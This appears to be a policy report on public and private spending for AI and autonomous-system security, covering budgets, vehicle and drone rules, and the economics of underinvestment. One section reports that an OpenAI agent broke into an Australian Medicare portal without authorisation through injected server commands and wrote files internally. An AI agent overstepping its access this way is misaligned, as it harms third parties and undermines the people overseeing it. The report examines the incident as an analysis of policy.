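| Economy | Public research on securing vehicles or autonomous systems | Cybersecurity rule for new cars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $11 million requested for 2024, including some safety research | Voluntary guidance, with recalls for dangerous defects |
| Britain | £3 million over several years, announced in 2020 | Regulation 155, for new types since June 2026 |
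| EU | | Regulation 155, for new types since 2022 and existing types since 2024 |
| Japan | | Regulation 155 |
| China | | National standard similar to Regulation 155 |

Of the five economies, the United States has the best-documented research budget but places the weakest obligation on manufacturers. A ranking by public spending alone would therefore favour the United States, even though European and Japanese law may prompt far more private spending on vehicle security.

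### What compliance costs

Adapting an existing model to Regulation 155 can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features, according to a July 2024 estimate by the market research company S&P Global Mobility. The cost matters most for models with low sales, since $1 million adds $10 per car when spread over 100,000 cars but $2,000 per car when spread over 500.

Some manufacturers stopped selling older models instead. S&P Global Mobility examined press reports about nine models and confirmed that the regulation had affected five: Porsche's Boxster, 718 Cayman and Macan, and Audi's R8 and TT. Sales could continue outside Europe in countries without the rule.

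Britain exempts the smallest producers from approval under Regulation 155, partly because of the cost. The exemption applies to its small-series route, which covers at most 250 or 500 vehicles depending on the category. Most respondents to the Department for Transport's consultation supported the exemption. Some argued that the risks were minimal and that compliance would be too expensive for such companies.

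The $1 million estimate for adapting older designs covers only part of what manufacturers spend on security. Companies also have to hire specialists and may run their own centres to monitor attacks. Newer designs avoid much of the retrofitting because their chips have security functions built in. As manufacturers replace old models, the visible cost of compliance will probably fall, even if they spend as much on security as before.

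If carmakers adapted 100 older models at $1 million each, they would spend $100 million, about nine times NHTSA's 2024 request. That would be a one-off cost, and only some of it would count as investment in the security of autonomous systems, because most of the vehicles would have human drivers.

Extending the rule to another country can cost much less than introducing it in the first one. In its original proposal, the UK Department for Transport expected "negligible" costs for manufacturers already selling in the EU, because most sell the same models in both markets. American buyers may benefit in the same way when they choose a car also sold in Europe.

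As with venture capital, this spending is hard to assign to one country. Germany's Continental, for example, bought the Israeli vehicle security company Argus in 2017.

### Drones and robots

Attackers can jam a drone's radio link or satellite navigation signal with noise, spoof the drone (for example, by sending a false navigation signal that makes it miscalculate its position), or break into its controls and take it over. Spending counts here only if it is meant to prevent such attacks, which excludes jammers aimed at other people's drones.

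Defence investment is growing much faster than most public security budgets. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego, 2026) cites an estimate that American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Private defence investment of all kinds exceeded $48 billion in 2025, driven by large deals for AI and drone companies. The paper cites a PitchBook report dated August 2025 for these totals, so they may be partly based on later updates or projections.

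Like other venture figures, these totals do not show how much goes towards security, which here means resisting jamming, spoofing or takeover. If the start-ups spent 1% of the $7.7 billion on protecting their machines, that would be $77 million, seven times NHTSA's 2024 request. Some of the $7.7 billion may pay for security, so comparing the full amount with a small security budget would exaggerate the gap.

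Protection is also hard to separate from a drone's other functions. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, because a jammer cannot block a signal inside a cable. The fibre protects the drone, but the drone also needs it to receive commands. Software that guides a drone to its target after it loses its radio link has a similar double purpose. An accountant could reasonably record the fibre or the software as a weapon component or as a security measure.

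Some military programmes specifically fund protection. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which began in 2012, developed software that resists hacking and tested it on a small drone and an unmanned helicopter. The US Army also buys navigation equipment that keeps working when an enemy interferes with GPS. Much of that equipment is for soldiers and crewed vehicles, so counting its whole budget would overstate spending on autonomous machines.

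Civilian robots have no direct equivalent of Regulation 155, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will have a similar effect on many of them. From December 2027 it will require makers of most products with digital components to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities. *Connected and Exposed* compares the Act's fines with the severe ones under the EU's data protection law. A manufacturer of warehouse robots will probably pay for compliance from its ordinary engineering budget, so its security spending will be as hard to identify as a carmaker's.

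### Searching the Pentagon's budget

*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020) is the most detailed attempt to measure American military research on autonomy, though it is now six years old. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues searched the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 research budget for words such as "unmanned", "robot" and "machine learning". Of the 2,312 budget components, the smallest items in the documents, 789 matched the autonomy terms and 287 matched the AI terms.

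Konaev and colleagues found that the total depended heavily on whether they counted whole programmes or only components. Whole programmes included money for unrelated research, but counting only components missed some money because not every project divided its budget that finely. They recommended treating the results as a guide to the military's priorities rather than as exact spending.

Konaev and colleagues cited a request of $1.7 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2021. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, nearly eight times as much. The two requests may not cover the same things, and the newer one includes buying drones and unmanned boats as well as developing them.

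Neither request shows how much would go to security. The search terms in the 2020 study did not include "jamming", "spoofing" or "cybersecurity". The study did count references to "trust", meaning whether soldiers would rely on the machines, and found them in only 18 of the 789 autonomy components. Researchers could repeat the search on current budget documents with terms for attacks and defences, but they would still have to read each entry, because a project that mentions jamming may be meant to protect a drone or to build a jammer.

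## Which economies lag once their size is taken into account?

Relative to population or GDP, the United States spends far less on its AI institute than Britain, Canada or Singapore. Britain spends eight times as much as the United States in cash, about 60 times as much relative to GDP, and nearly 400 times as much relative to private AI investment. India's known spending is even lower than that of the United States. The United States does much better on private funding and research papers. China's spending is too poorly documented to rank.

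### American and British budgets by size

Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The £240 million in the 2025 settlement therefore covers four years, and the institute faced a 9% cut in its annual budget before the October 2026 package. DSIT says the money is enough to maintain current operations and warns that all its figures are a guide.

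At $1.34 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million. CAISI's appropriation is $10 million. The table divides both by round figures for population (70 million and 340 million), GDP ($4 trillion and $31 trillion) and government spending (£1.4 trillion for Britain and $7 trillion for the American federal government). Private AI investment in 2025 was $5.9 billion in Britain and $285.9 billion in the United States. The last column shows what the United States would have to spend to match Britain.

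| Measure | Britain | United States | American budget needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $80 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| Per resident | $1.15 | 3 cents | $390 million |
| Per $1 million of GDP | $20 | 32 cents | $620 million |
| Per $1 million of government spending | $43 | $1.43 | $300 million |
| Per $1 million of private AI investment | $13,600 | $35 | $3.9 billion |

Britain leads in every row of the table, but the budget CAISI would need to match it ranges from $80 million to $3.9 billion, depending on the row. An advocate can therefore defend almost any budget target for CAISI with a real statistic.

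GDP shows what a country can afford, and government spending shows how much priority its politicians give the work. Private AI investment is a rough guide to how much there is to protect, since the most valuable model weights belong to American companies, but it is also the least stable measure. Whittaker's *AI and the Economy* ranks Britain third in the world for 2025, while the OECD's venture capital figures put British investment much higher and American investment lower. Using the OECD figures reduces the matching budget from $3.9 billion to $1.1 billion.

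Comparing these budgets with government spending on AI gives a similar result. Stanford HAI found that Britain committed $454 million to public AI contracts in 2024, and the institute's budget equals about 18% of that. American contracts and grants came to $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year, and CAISI's budget equals 0.6% of that average. The comparison is loose because the American total includes grants and the British one does not.

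Counting American spending more generously narrows the gap with Britain but does not close it. If all $55 million of NIST's AI research money counted, Britain would still spend 11 times as much relative to GDP. If Congress granted the $27 million to $28 million requested for CAISI and Britain spread its extra £120 million over three or four years, Britain would spend about 35 times as much relative to GDP, down from about 60 times.

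Secret and military budgets could matter more. For the United States to match Britain's spending as a share of GDP, DARPA and the National Security Agency would have to spend about $610 million a year on AI security, even if GCHQ spends nothing.

### How the ranking moves

The ranking changes when smaller countries are included. These are the five countries with a usable annual figure for an institute or its nearest equivalent, with each country's rank in brackets. Singapore's budget is unconfirmed, and India's figure covers one programme.

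| Country | Cash per year | Per resident | Per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $80 million (1) | $1.15 (2) | $20 (1) |
| United States | $10 million (2) | 3 cents (4) | 32 cents (4) |
| Singapore | $8 million (3) | $1.30 (1) | $13 (2) |
| Canada | $7 million (4) | 17 cents (3) | $3 (3) |
| India | $0.5 million (5) | 0.03 cents (5) | 11 cents (5) |

The United States drops from second to fourth when investment is adjusted for either measure of size. Even the $84 million centre that IFP proposes would cost $2.70 per million dollars of GDP, slightly less than Canada has already promised.

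Relative to its size, the EU's spending would be close to that of the United States. Staff in the AI Office's safety unit cost an estimated $5 million to $9 million a year, which is one or two cents per resident and 24 to 43 cents per million dollars of GDP. These figures exclude member states' spending.

Adjusting for size can make small countries' spending look more adequate than it is, however. Testing a new model for weaknesses takes about the same staff and computing power whether the country has six million people or 340 million. IFP estimates that even a limited centre would cost $26 million a year at American salaries. By that standard only Britain spends enough, and Singapore's high budget per resident buys less testing than its rank suggests. Small countries can share some of the cost, as members of the international network of AI institutes have done by testing models jointly.

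### Where does $850 million come from?

IFP states that if the United States spent the same fraction of its total government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on its institute, CAISI would receive $850 million a year. IFP does not show how it calculated this figure, which is hard to reproduce.

In 2025/26 the British institute had £66 million, which was 0.0048% of Britain's public spending of about £1.37 trillion. The same share of a $7 trillion US federal budget is about $340 million, or 40% of IFP's figure.

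The federal budget may be the wrong figure to compare with British public spending, which includes schools, policing and local services. American states and cities pay for much of this. All levels of American government together spend roughly $11 trillion. Applying Britain's share to that total gives $530 million, still well short of $850 million.

The $850 million figure is 0.012% of the $7 trillion US federal budget. For Britain's £66 million to be the same share, the British budget would have to be about £540 billion. That is close to the day-to-day budgets of British government departments, which total a little over £500 billion and exclude state pensions, most benefits and debt interest. IFP may have used a figure of this kind. If so, the comparison is uneven, because the US total includes Social Security and debt interest.

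The October package has since made IFP's claim more accurate. The British institute now gets £90 million to £100 million a year. To match that as a share of federal spending, the United States would need to spend $450 million to $500 million a year, or $710 million to $790 million as a share of spending by all levels of government. IFP's figure is probably still too high, but its argument does not depend on that figure, because even the lowest estimate here, $300 million, is 30 times CAISI's appropriation.

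### An earlier version of the claim

In September 2024 Representative Haley Stevens told the House science committee that the United States was underfunding its institute. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, supported her claim, finding that the United States had announced less money than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore.

The headline result compared totals that covered different periods. Canada's C$50 million was for five years, for example, while the American $10 million was for about one. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged this and called American funding "middling at best" on an annual basis. The annual American budget was larger than Canada's and about the same as the EU's, though the group had to assume that the EU's initial budget would last five years. Its better argument was that the United States invested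 far more in AI than any of the others, so an average budget was small for its AI industry.

That argument has become stronger. CAISI's appropriation is still $10 million, but American private investment in AI has roughly quadrupled, from $67 billion in 2023 to $286 billion in 2025. The budget has shrunk by about three-quarters relative to that investment. Britain, meanwhile, has turned a start-up grant into a settled annual budget and added to it.

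### Staff, start-ups and research papers

Staff numbers avoid some of the problems with comparing budgets. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, or about 1.4 per million residents. Japan's has around 23 staff in total, or 0.2 per million, and the EU AI Office's safety unit has 40, or 0.1 per million. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, CAISI's appropriation could pay for at most 29 people, which is also about 0.1 per million.

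Venture capital reverses the American position. Security start-ups in the United States have raised about $200 for every million dollars of GDP, by the Software Strategies Blog's count, while Israeli ones have raised about $1,200. Germany's share of the world total was under 10%, or at most about $170 per million dollars of GDP, so it trails the United States. Britain's share was also under 10%, but that puts it at no more than $215, so it may or may not lag. These sums include money raised by firms that sell AI for cyber defence.

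Between 2017 and 2022, American researchers also published more papers on AI safety and security than the size of their economy would predict, and Chinese researchers fewer. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which has the best available count, found that roughly 40% of AI safety papers in that period had an American author and about 12% had a Chinese one. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world GDP and China for about a sixth. The count includes security papers under safety, and there is no current count for AI security alone. Chinese output in AI has grown quickly since 2022, and such counts tend to miss work published in Chinese.

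### What 24 countries have in place

Another approach is to assess what a country's efforts have produced. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led such an assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. It covers 24 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, India, Japan and the three largest EU members.

The assessors answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it had an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on every indicator. A country in tier S or A has "relatively stable arrangements".

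The indicator for red-teaming and auditing shows how this works. It rests on four facts:

- domestic institutions have published the results of attacks on specific AI systems;
- the country has arrangements for assessing systems before release;
- domestic institutions have published tests of whole systems or agents;
- the government has issued guidance on how to test.

A country reaches tier A if the first and third facts hold, or if the second, third and fourth do. A country that requires tests before release and has issued official guidance would be in tier B if nobody there had published a result.

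Fewer than 40% of the countries, or nine at most, reached tier A or S on this indicator. The countries did no better on other indicators close to AI security. About a third had stable arrangements for controlling what AI agents may do, fewer than 30% for securing training data and supply chains, and about a fifth for restricting how risky systems are deployed, but about two-thirds had such arrangements for setting standards. Qiao and colleagues attribute the uneven progress in research and red-teaming to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the tiers with spending.

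The assessment records funding only as a yes or no. A government with a dedicated fund for AI safety research gets the same answer whether the fund holds $500,000 or $80 million. The tiers are a useful check on budget comparisons because a large budget cannot raise a country's tier by itself, but they do not show how much testing a country does.

The 13 high-income countries did much better overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries, which include China and Brazil, and than India, Egypt and Ethiopia, the three poorest in the sample. Some of this gap may reflect where AI developers are based, since a company's published tests count towards its home country's tier.

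Qiao and colleagues used only public information available by the end of August 2026. A "no" means only that they found no evidence, so a country that tests models in secret would look unprepared. They also excluded military AI and gave no credit for general cybersecurity laws that do not mention AI, so UN Regulation 155 would not raise a country's tier. France, Germany and Italy all received credit for EU rules. Qiao and colleagues did not combine the tiers into national scores, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Contributors to the report included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how China appears.

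### Which economies lag, and on what?

The judgements below combine these measures with the rules for carmakers. They are most certain where several measures agree and least certain where a single missing budget could reverse the result, as with India. India's one known programme spends about a third as much as the United States relative to GDP, so if other Indian agencies together spend twice as much on this work as that programme, the two countries are roughly level.

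| Economy | Where it lags | Where it does not | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Institute budget, on every measure of size; duties on carmakers | Start-up funding, research papers | High for the institute, low for public spending as a whole |
| Britain | No clear lag in the known figures | Institute budget and staff | High for the institute, low for private spending |
| EU | AI Office staff relative to population; start-up funding in Germany | Duties on carmakers | Medium for the AI Office, low overall because most national budgets are missing |
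| China | Possibly research papers relative to GDP | Duties on carmakers | Very low |
| Japan | Institute staff relative to population | Duties on carmakers | Medium |
| Canada | Institute budget, compared with Britain | Institute budget, compared with the United States | Medium |
| India | Known public funding, on every measure of size | No measure with usable data | Medium in cash, low relative to GDP |
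| Singapore | Total budget, which is small for testing advanced models | Budget relative to population and GDP | Low, because the budget is unconfirmed |
| Israel | Unknown, for lack of a public budget figure | Start-up funding relative to GDP | Medium for start-ups, none for public spending |
| South Korea and Australia | Unknown, for lack of a firm annual budget | Unknown | None |

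## Why do companies spend less on security than society would want?

A company pays the full cost of its security but bears only part of the harm when that security fails, so it tends to spend too little. In a standard economic model, a firm that would lose £10 million in a breach spends about £216,000 to prevent it. If the same breach would also cost other people £30 million, the best amount for society as a whole is about £532,000. The gap widens when buyers cannot judge security, when companies are under pressure to launch early, and when rivals can copy their research. Liability and insurance can narrow it, but only if someone can measure the risk and pay for the harm.

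### How much a firm spends to protect itself

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model. A firm wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. It estimates its expected loss by multiplying the loss it would suffer in a breach, the probability of an attack, and the probability that an attack would succeed. In the model, the firm can change only the last of these, by spending an amount *z* on top of the security it already has. Each extra pound reduces that probability by less than the one before. The firm chooses *z* to minimise the sum of *z* and the expected loss that remains.

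Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it £10 million, so its expected loss is £1 million. Spending *z* on security cuts the probability to 0.1/(1 + *z*/£100,000). The first £100,000 halves the probability to 5% and reduces the expected loss by £500,000. The second cuts the probability to 3.3% and reduces the expected loss by another £167,000. A third would reduce the expected loss by only £83,000, less than the £100,000 spent.

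The firm minimises its total cost by spending until the last pound saves exactly one pound. Its total cost is £1 million/(1 + *z*/£100,000) + *z*, which is lowest when (1 + *z*/£100,000)² = 10, or when *z* is about £216,000. The firm accepts the remaining 3.2% probability of a breach because reducing it further would cost more than it saved.

The firm in this example spends 22% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad classes of breach function (the formula that links spending to the probability of a breach), the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The exact limit is 1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. This is a maximum rather than a recommended level of spending, and with the formula used here, the best share never exceeds 25%.

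A less well-known result is that firms may sensibly spend little on their most vulnerable systems. In the second class of function, spending raises the original probability that an attack succeeds to a higher power, so £100,000 might turn a probability *v* into *v*². Suppose an attack is certain to happen and would cost the firm £10 million if it succeeded. If the attack has a 50% chance of success, the first £100,000 cuts that to 25% and saves an expected £2.5 million, and the firm spends about £510,000 in total. If the attack has a 99% chance of success, the same £100,000 cuts it only to 98% and saves £99,000, so the firm spends nothing, although its expected loss before any spending is almost twice as high.

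This may help explain low spending on prompt injection. A company that thinks no filter will stop a determined attacker has little reason to buy one, even if its agents are highly exposed. It could still limit the damage by giving the agents fewer permissions, but the model leaves that option out because it treats the loss as fixed.

### Does the 37% ceiling hold?

The maximum share of its expected loss that a company should spend on security depends on how spending changes the probability of a breach. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a function for this relationship that meets all of the model's original conditions and makes it worthwhile to spend almost 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, the paper finds cases where the share is close to 100%.

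A firm can have reason to spend nearly all of its expected loss on security when it can remove a threat completely. Suppose the expected loss is £1 million, a complete fix costs £950,000, and each pound spent on the fix reduces that loss by the same amount. Each pound then saves slightly more than a pound, so the firm should pay for the whole fix, which costs 95% of its expected loss. Moving model weights to a machine with no outside connection might come close to eliminating the risk of some kinds of theft.

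Later mathematicians showed that the ceiling holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, as *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) explains. Roughly, this means that each extra pound removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the pound before. This condition is plausible for many ordinary defences, but it fails where a half-finished defence is nearly useless, as when a company encrypts its model weights but leaves the key on the same server.

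The model also allows only the defender to make choices. Real attackers respond, and a developer whose weights become more valuable will attract better-funded thieves. The model also leaves out timing, although attacks often come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the model so that each attack makes another more likely for a while and defences lose value with age. In the paper's simulations, firms that adjusted spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than firms with a fixed plan.

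The model's most important limit for AI is that Gordon and Loeb did not intend it to cover "national/public assets" or catastrophic losses. This is because it assumes a firm that cares only about its average loss. Such a firm would treat a 1% chance of losing £1 billion like a certain loss of £10 million, even if the larger loss could bankrupt it. The weights of a leading AI model may well be too valuable, to their owner and to governments, for the 37% rule to apply.

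Nobody can therefore use the rule to show that a particular AI developer spends too little. Doing so would require estimating the developer's breach function, which takes evidence about whether spending prevents breaches. The model is more useful for showing that a firm's spending depends on whose losses it counts, and most of the objections do not affect this point.

### Harm to people outside the firm

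Now suppose the breach would also cause £30 million of harm to others, such as customers whose data a thief sells. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. The firm's own loss is still £10 million, so it still spends £216,000. The total loss to society is £40 million, and the best amount to spend on security is about £532,000, which would cut the breach probability to 1.6%.

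Spending the extra £316,000 would reduce the firm's expected losses by only £158,000, so the firm is better off refusing. But the spending would also save everyone else £474,000, leaving society as a whole £316,000 better off.

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added externalities to the model in 2015. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), they combined the firm's private losses with the costs to other organisations and individuals, and applied the same kind of ceiling to the total. In the example, society should spend no more than 37% of £4 million, or about £1.5 million. The best amount is well under that. Quadrupling the loss multiplies the best amount by only about 2.5, because each extra pound buys less protection.

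*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), from the US government's Council of Economic Advisers, follows the same reasoning and warns that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" by private firms. If underinvestment is rational, better information or training would not persuade a firm to spend money that mainly protects other people.

Externalities can also cause overspending. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended the model to include diverted attacks. If one bank strengthens its chatbot and the attackers move on to another bank, part of the first bank's spending has shifted harm instead of preventing it. Firms could then spend too much on defences that only redirect attackers, and too little on those that help everyone, such as reporting a flaw to the AI model's developer.

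### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how an AI company can harm people who are not its customers. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching the cost of public healthcare, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that it got in without an account or password by making the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page.

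Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Hollingworth (2026) said in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that it might also have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI described access to aggregate statistics and internal file names, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in late September.

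OpenAI found the activity in mid-August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Albanese complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The delay was itself an externality, because Services Australia could not investigate a breach it did not know about.

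The agency was also slow to act. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that its staff read OpenAI's email on 11 September, alerted the national signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes government emails and texts that also point to delays in Canberra.

Australian taxpayers paid for officials to investigate a problem that an American company's agent had caused. OpenAI was embarrassed, but it probably suffered less than Australia did. The case does not prove that OpenAI spent too little, because the agent got in through a flaw in the portal, which means Services Australia could also have prevented the breach. It was also mainly a safety failure, since no attacker directed the agent, but the precautions that might have prevented it also restrain hijacked agents.

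### Blind buyers, early launches and copied research

Customers could pay more for secure products, but they usually cannot tell which products are secure. Suppose one company spends heavily on testing its customer-service agent and charges £60 a month, while a rival skips the tests and charges £50. Both companies advertise "enterprise-grade security". Most buyers will choose the cheaper agent, and the careful company will have to cut either its price or its testing. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, with used cars as his example.

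Many buyers do not try to check whether AI tools are secure. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, although 66% expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year. More may have such a process now, but it helps only if the seller reveals enough about the tool for the buyer to assess its security.

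Security work costs a company more when it delays a product's launch. If a three-month security review delays a product that would earn £1 million a month, the review costs £3 million in lost sales on top of the testers' fees. A rival may also sign up customers who are then hard to win back. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an "existential race" for market share among the most advanced AI developers, which pulls research money towards new capabilities.

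Trout also argues that developers do too little safety research because the upfront costs are high and much of the benefit goes to others. Security research has the same problem. A developer that spends £5 million on a reliable defence against prompt injection protects its own customers, but once it publishes the method or its engineers change jobs, competitors can protect theirs for much less. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

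Damage to one company's reputation can also spread to others. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry suffered, including operators with good records. A comparable AI accident would hurt even careful developers, so being careful protects a company's reputation less than it should. Trout adds that founders of young companies are often overconfident, and that a firm expecting a government rescue has less to fear from disaster. Much of this analysis comes from economic theory, which identifies pressures that probably exist but does not measure how much spending they prevent.

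### Why researchers publish more attacks than defences

Like companies, academic researchers have incentives that favour something other than protection. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 papers that review parts of the field. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them, with an average of 2.15.

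The ratio varies greatly with where researchers publish:

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 189 | 90 | 2.1 |
| AI conferences and journals | 332 | 297 | 1.1 |

All four leading security conferences published more papers on attacks than on defences, with about 2 to 3.5 attack papers for every defence paper. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest AI conferences, published slightly more papers on defences than on attacks.

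Zhang attributes the imbalance mainly to different standards of proof. An attack succeeds if it breaks one model once, under conditions the researcher chose. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, against attackers who know about it, without making the models slower or less useful. A later paper can also break the defence and make it look like a failure. Academics can often demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, while a working defence may need new hardware or years of maintenance that only a company can provide.

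However, leaving out a single review can change the overall ratio by about as much as the imbalance itself. Before duplicates were removed, the 16 reviews together cited 1.4 attack papers per defence paper. One review, on attacks against models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, cited 172 attack papers and only five on defence, and leaving it out lowers the figure to 1.1. Leaving out a review of mathematically guaranteed defences raises it to 1.9. The difference between security and AI venues is more convincing, because all four top security conferences show the same pattern.

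There may be good reasons to publish more papers on attacks than on defences. Defenders have to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and Zhang accepts that some newer areas may still need more attack research. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so published papers understate the work on protection. Zhang replies that the gap widened as the field grew, even though researchers had already studied some kinds of attack thoroughly. Unless funders require a defence, a grant for "AI security research" may well pay for another demonstration of a known weakness.

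### Who pays along the AI supply chain?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how an AI model's provider and the firms that build products with it divide the work of making those products safer. The paper covers accidents such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, not attacks. But its formula for the cost of accidents has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions, and the provider and firms would face a similar bargaining problem over security.

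In the model, one provider serves several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use a chatbot. Events happen in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on making its own version safer.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The provider's investment helps every agency, while each agency's own spending helps only that agency. When the provider invests more, agencies cut their own spending, but total protection never falls.

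Tsoy found that the agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each hopes to take sales from the others. The provider may invest too little, because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose a safer model would be worth £50,000 to each of ten agencies, and the provider can bargain for half of that. It would earn £250,000 from an improvement worth £500,000. If the improvement costs £300,000, the provider will not make it, even though the agencies would together be willing to pay for it.

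In the model, minimum standards for the provider or the agencies never reduce total investment, and they raise it if they are strict enough to matter. They also cut profits, and very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies to do without AI. Fines for accidents have similar effects. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but taxpayers fund them. A subsidy to the provider could solve the bargaining problem directly.

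These results depend on the generous assumptions that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, the agencies are alike, and AI does not push any of them out of business. The model also excludes catastrophes. It is harder to apply to security because it assumes that accidents become rarer at a predictable rate as the provider adds training data, whereas attackers look for whatever the training missed. The argument about the provider's share of the benefit is simpler and probably applies to security too.

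### Can liability close the gap?

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes to others. If courts enforced it perfectly, the firm in the earlier example would face the full £40 million and would choose to spend £532,000 without any regulator telling it to. In practice, victims may not know who harmed them, may be unable to prove it, or may live in another country. Farrow and Szanton examined legal cases to estimate how much outside harm firms cause and how much of it courts make them pay for.

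A company also cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". The table applies the same formula to different levels of liability:

| What a breach would cost the firm | Total | Spending on security | Remaining breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own loss | £10 million | £216,000 | 3.2% |
| Its own loss and damages, but it goes bankrupt at £20 million | £20 million | £347,000 | 2.2% |
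| Its own loss and half the harm to others | £25 million | £400,000 | 2.0% |
| Its own loss and all the harm to others | £40 million | £532,000 | 1.6% |

Making the firm liable for half the outside harm closes more than half of the spending gap. But the bankruptcy limit matters more as the possible harm grows. If the breach could cause £1 billion of harm, a firm with £20 million would still spend only £347,000 on security.

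Which company in a supply chain is liable may have little effect on investment. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the travel agencies to the AI provider leaves investment unchanged, because the provider charges higher fees. Adding new liability usually raises investment if the companies can prevent most accidents. If they cannot, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable and can even reduce investment. Victims, however, might care a great deal which company is liable, since a large provider is more likely to be able to pay.

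### Can insurance?

Insurance solves part of the bankruptcy problem, because an insurer can pay claims that would ruin the company, but it can also make companies careless. Suppose an insurer covers the whole £10 million loss for a fixed premium of £1 million a year. The company then gains nothing from better security and spends nothing on it, which economists call moral hazard. If the insurer instead inspects the company's defences and sets the premium to match the remaining risk, security spending reduces the premium by as much as it reduces the expected loss, so the company again spends £216,000.

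Insurers can do more than adjust prices. Trout lists cases in which they audited customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. In other cases they charged too little to win business, or settled for superficial checks. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard. To judge an AI company's defences, an insurer needs much of the information that buyers lack, but it has more money at stake and can demand access.

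Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that hit bystanders, because customers already put some pressure on companies over harm to themselves. Trout proposes requiring only a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. An insurer owned by just one company would not meet the requirement. The shared insurer could collect information on all the major developers and pay for research that benefits them all. But it would have little experience from which to estimate the chance of a disaster, and no competitor to reveal a bad estimate.

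Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the paper but whose business could grow if governments required AI insurance. Trout acknowledges that the market is unlikely to produce this insurer by itself, so the proposal needs a government to act first.

### What public money could buy

If companies will not pay for protection that mainly benefits others, governments can pay for it, require it or provide it themselves. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. After initial interviews, 14 participants scored the options at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out.

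The agenda gives two reasons for public spending on AI developers' security. Each additional layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. Some defences against the best-funded states also need powers that a company does not have, such as counterintelligence. The authors suggest that governments should provide or help pay for:

- secure computing sites, perhaps based on the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets;
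- government hackers who test developers' defences using methods that private testers cannot match;
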